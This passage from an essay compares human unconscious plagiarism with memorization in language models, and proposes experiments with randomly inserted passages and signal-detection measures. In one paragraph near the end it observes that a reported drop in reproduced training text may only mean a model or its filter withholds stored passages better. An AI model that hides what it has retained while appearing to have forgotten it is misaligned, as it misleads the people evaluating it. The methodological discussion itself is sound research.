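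Now suppose the developers train the models to be more cautious about labeling a text "seen". The models then give that label to 21% of the exposed invented passages and 4% of the unexposed ones. The share of exposed passages they identify has fallen by more than half, but d′ is 0.94, almost the same as before, so the training changed their bias and barely affected their ability to distinguish exposed passages from unexposed ones.

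### What the results would mean

The invented passages are the easiest to interpret because the models could hardly produce them by chance.

| Result for invented passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Exposure raises the probability of the real continuation, but the models reproduce no more passages | Training left a trace that ordinary output would not reveal |
| Exposure increases reproduction in continuation but not in original writing | The models stored the wording but need its opening to produce it |
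| Exposure increases repeats in original writing, and judgements are at chance | The models copy passages that they cannot identify, the closest counterpart to unconscious plagiarism |
| Exposure increases repeats in original writing, and judgements are well above chance | The models can often identify passages but do not reliably avoid repeating them |
| Exposed models mention rent paid in painted eggs, but in new words | The models learned the content, and a count of matching words would miss it |

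The researchers should examine the repeated passages to distinguish the two explanations that involve repeats in original writing. In the example, the exposed models repeated 30 invented passages. If the models called 27 of these "seen", they could identify most of what they had copied, as many of Marsh, Landau and Hicks's participants could when they later saw a list of ideas. If they called only three "seen", they would have missed most of what they had copied, however well they judged the other passages.

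If models often reproduce a common passage, and do so equally often whether or not it was in their training data, this shows only that adding the passage made no difference. The models may have learned how people write returns policies, for example, or they may have stored a nearly identical policy from another shop. The researchers would have to search the rest of the training data to find out which.

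### What existing studies have tested

The Hubble models come closest to the combined test, because Wei and colleagues inserted passages and invented biographies at random and tested whether the models could continue them. They also measured how well the models' probabilities separate inserted texts from omitted ones. For passages from little-known books, the AUC of the largest model trained on the most data was 0.54 after one copy, 0.73 after 16 and almost 1 after 64. If such a model's answers in the judgement task stayed at chance after 64 copies, they would not reflect information that is present in its probabilities.

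Another part of the Hubble experiment separates memory for wording from memory for meaning. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted one of each pair at random, and tested which one the model assigned a higher probability. Because the choice was random, a general preference for better-written sentences can't explain a consistent preference for the inserted ones.

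They also trained models on several paraphrases of each biography. Given only a person's name, the larger of these models supplied personal details better than a model trained on many exact copies. Exact repetition may therefore improve recitation, while varied wording makes the facts easier to retrieve in a new context. But training on paraphrased test questions did not enable the models to answer the original questions, so the advantage does not extend to every kind of material.

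The form of the question also matters. Wei and colleagues inserted chats in which invented users revealed something about themselves. When given a username and ten descriptions, a model chose the right description at close to the chance rate of 10%. When given the description and ten usernames, the best model chose correctly 34% of the time for chats repeated 64 times. A model that fails one version of the judgement task may therefore still have stored what it needs to answer another.

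Hubble has no original-writing task and does not ask the models whether they trained on a passage. Aerni and colleagues measured how much existing text models reproduce in ordinary writing, but they had no OUT models. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) covers reports about whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from training, not whether a particular passage was in the training data. The missing experiment would test both original writing and judgement on passages assigned at random. To save compute, researchers could include it in a shared training run like the one in *Train Once, Answer All*.

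### Where the analogy fails

People infer the source of a memory from details such as voices and places. A language model may store nothing similar, because in ordinary training it processes the text of a web page and usually little else that could identify the occasion on which it learned something.

An experiment in *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) complicates this argument. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model in six stages, each teaching it facts about a different group of people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal activity to distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. With further training, the model could itself report the stage for about 80% of names it had not practiced on. The researchers checked whether the model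 was simply more confident about recent names, but confidence did not fully explain the result.

Training can leave a trace of when a model learned something, but the trace seems to combine how recently and how much the model trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on an early group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, and extra training on a group moved it the same way. The trace is closer to a person's sense that a name is fresh in the mind than to a memory of where they heard it. The researchers also taught the model the facts in separate blocks, while developers usually mix documents from many sources throughout pretraining.

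Developers could add the missing source information during training, as Khalifa and colleagues did with document identifiers. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a similar method that uses source labels. The lack of source memory therefore results from ordinary training and isn't necessarily common to all language models. Developers can't apply the *DebugLM* method to a model that has finished training, and nobody knows whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources.

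Another problem with the analogy is that unconscious plagiarism requires a mistaken belief about where an idea came from, but a model can output a stored passage without any belief about its origin. If the model adds that the passage is original, it may do so because people often write such things, rather than because it believes this. The original-writing task doesn't require a belief, since it measures only whether a model repeats text after being told not to.

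A scientist may ask a model for an idea, receive one from an existing paper without a citation, and publish it as new. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) proposes the term "automated plagiarism" for such cases, where the misattribution comes from the way models generate text and not from anyone's intent. In unconscious plagiarism, the same person has met the idea before and mistakenly believes it is new. Here, the scientist holds the false belief but may never have read the paper, while the model was trained on the paper but need not believe anything.

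The scale of exposure also differs greatly between people and models. Participants in most plagiarism experiments meet each idea once or a few times, among a few dozen others. A model trains on billions or trillions of tokens, and a famous sentence may appear in thousands of documents, so every realistic model has been exposed to it. Nik Khah therefore suggests inserting unique passages during pretraining, as the combined test does. The results then apply to passages with a known number of copies and may not extend to a line from *Hamlet*.

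The delay between study and test has no exact counterpart in a language model. A person can forget a passage over a week, but a model's parameters change only with further training. The nearest equivalent to a delay is the amount of other text the model trains on after the passage. Researchers should therefore record when each passage appeared in training, because a passage from the last day has had a much shorter "delay" than one from the first.

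Other differences make models easier to study than people. Nobody could check everything George Harrison had heard before 1970, or test what he would have written if he had never heard "He's So Fine". With an open model, researchers can search the training data, retrain without a text, and repeat the same request thousands of times. They can also calculate the probability of a passage that never appears in the output. Psychologists have to infer much of this from a few answers per person.

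### Lessons that carry over

The methods that transfer best assume nothing about how memory works. Comparing exposed and unexposed groups works for both people and models, as long as texts are randomly assigned to the groups. Separating discrimination from bias also works for both, because any series of yes-or-no answers can reflect both discrimination and bias.

Measuring production and checking separately may matter even more for models than for people. Suppose a developer reports that a new version of a model reproduces 90% fewer passages from its training data. If the probabilities it assigns to those passages have fallen to the OUT models' level, the new version has probably lost most of what it stored. If the probabilities have hardly changed, the developer has only made the model or its filter better at withholding the passages.

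Explanations of human errors transfer less well. Perfect and Stark argue that people claim ideas they have improved as their own because they remember the effort of improving them. A model might also repeat a passage more often after training on improved versions of it, but the extra near-duplicates would be enough to explain that. To apply the human explanation to a model, researchers would need to show that the model had stored a trace of revising the passage and used it when judging the source.
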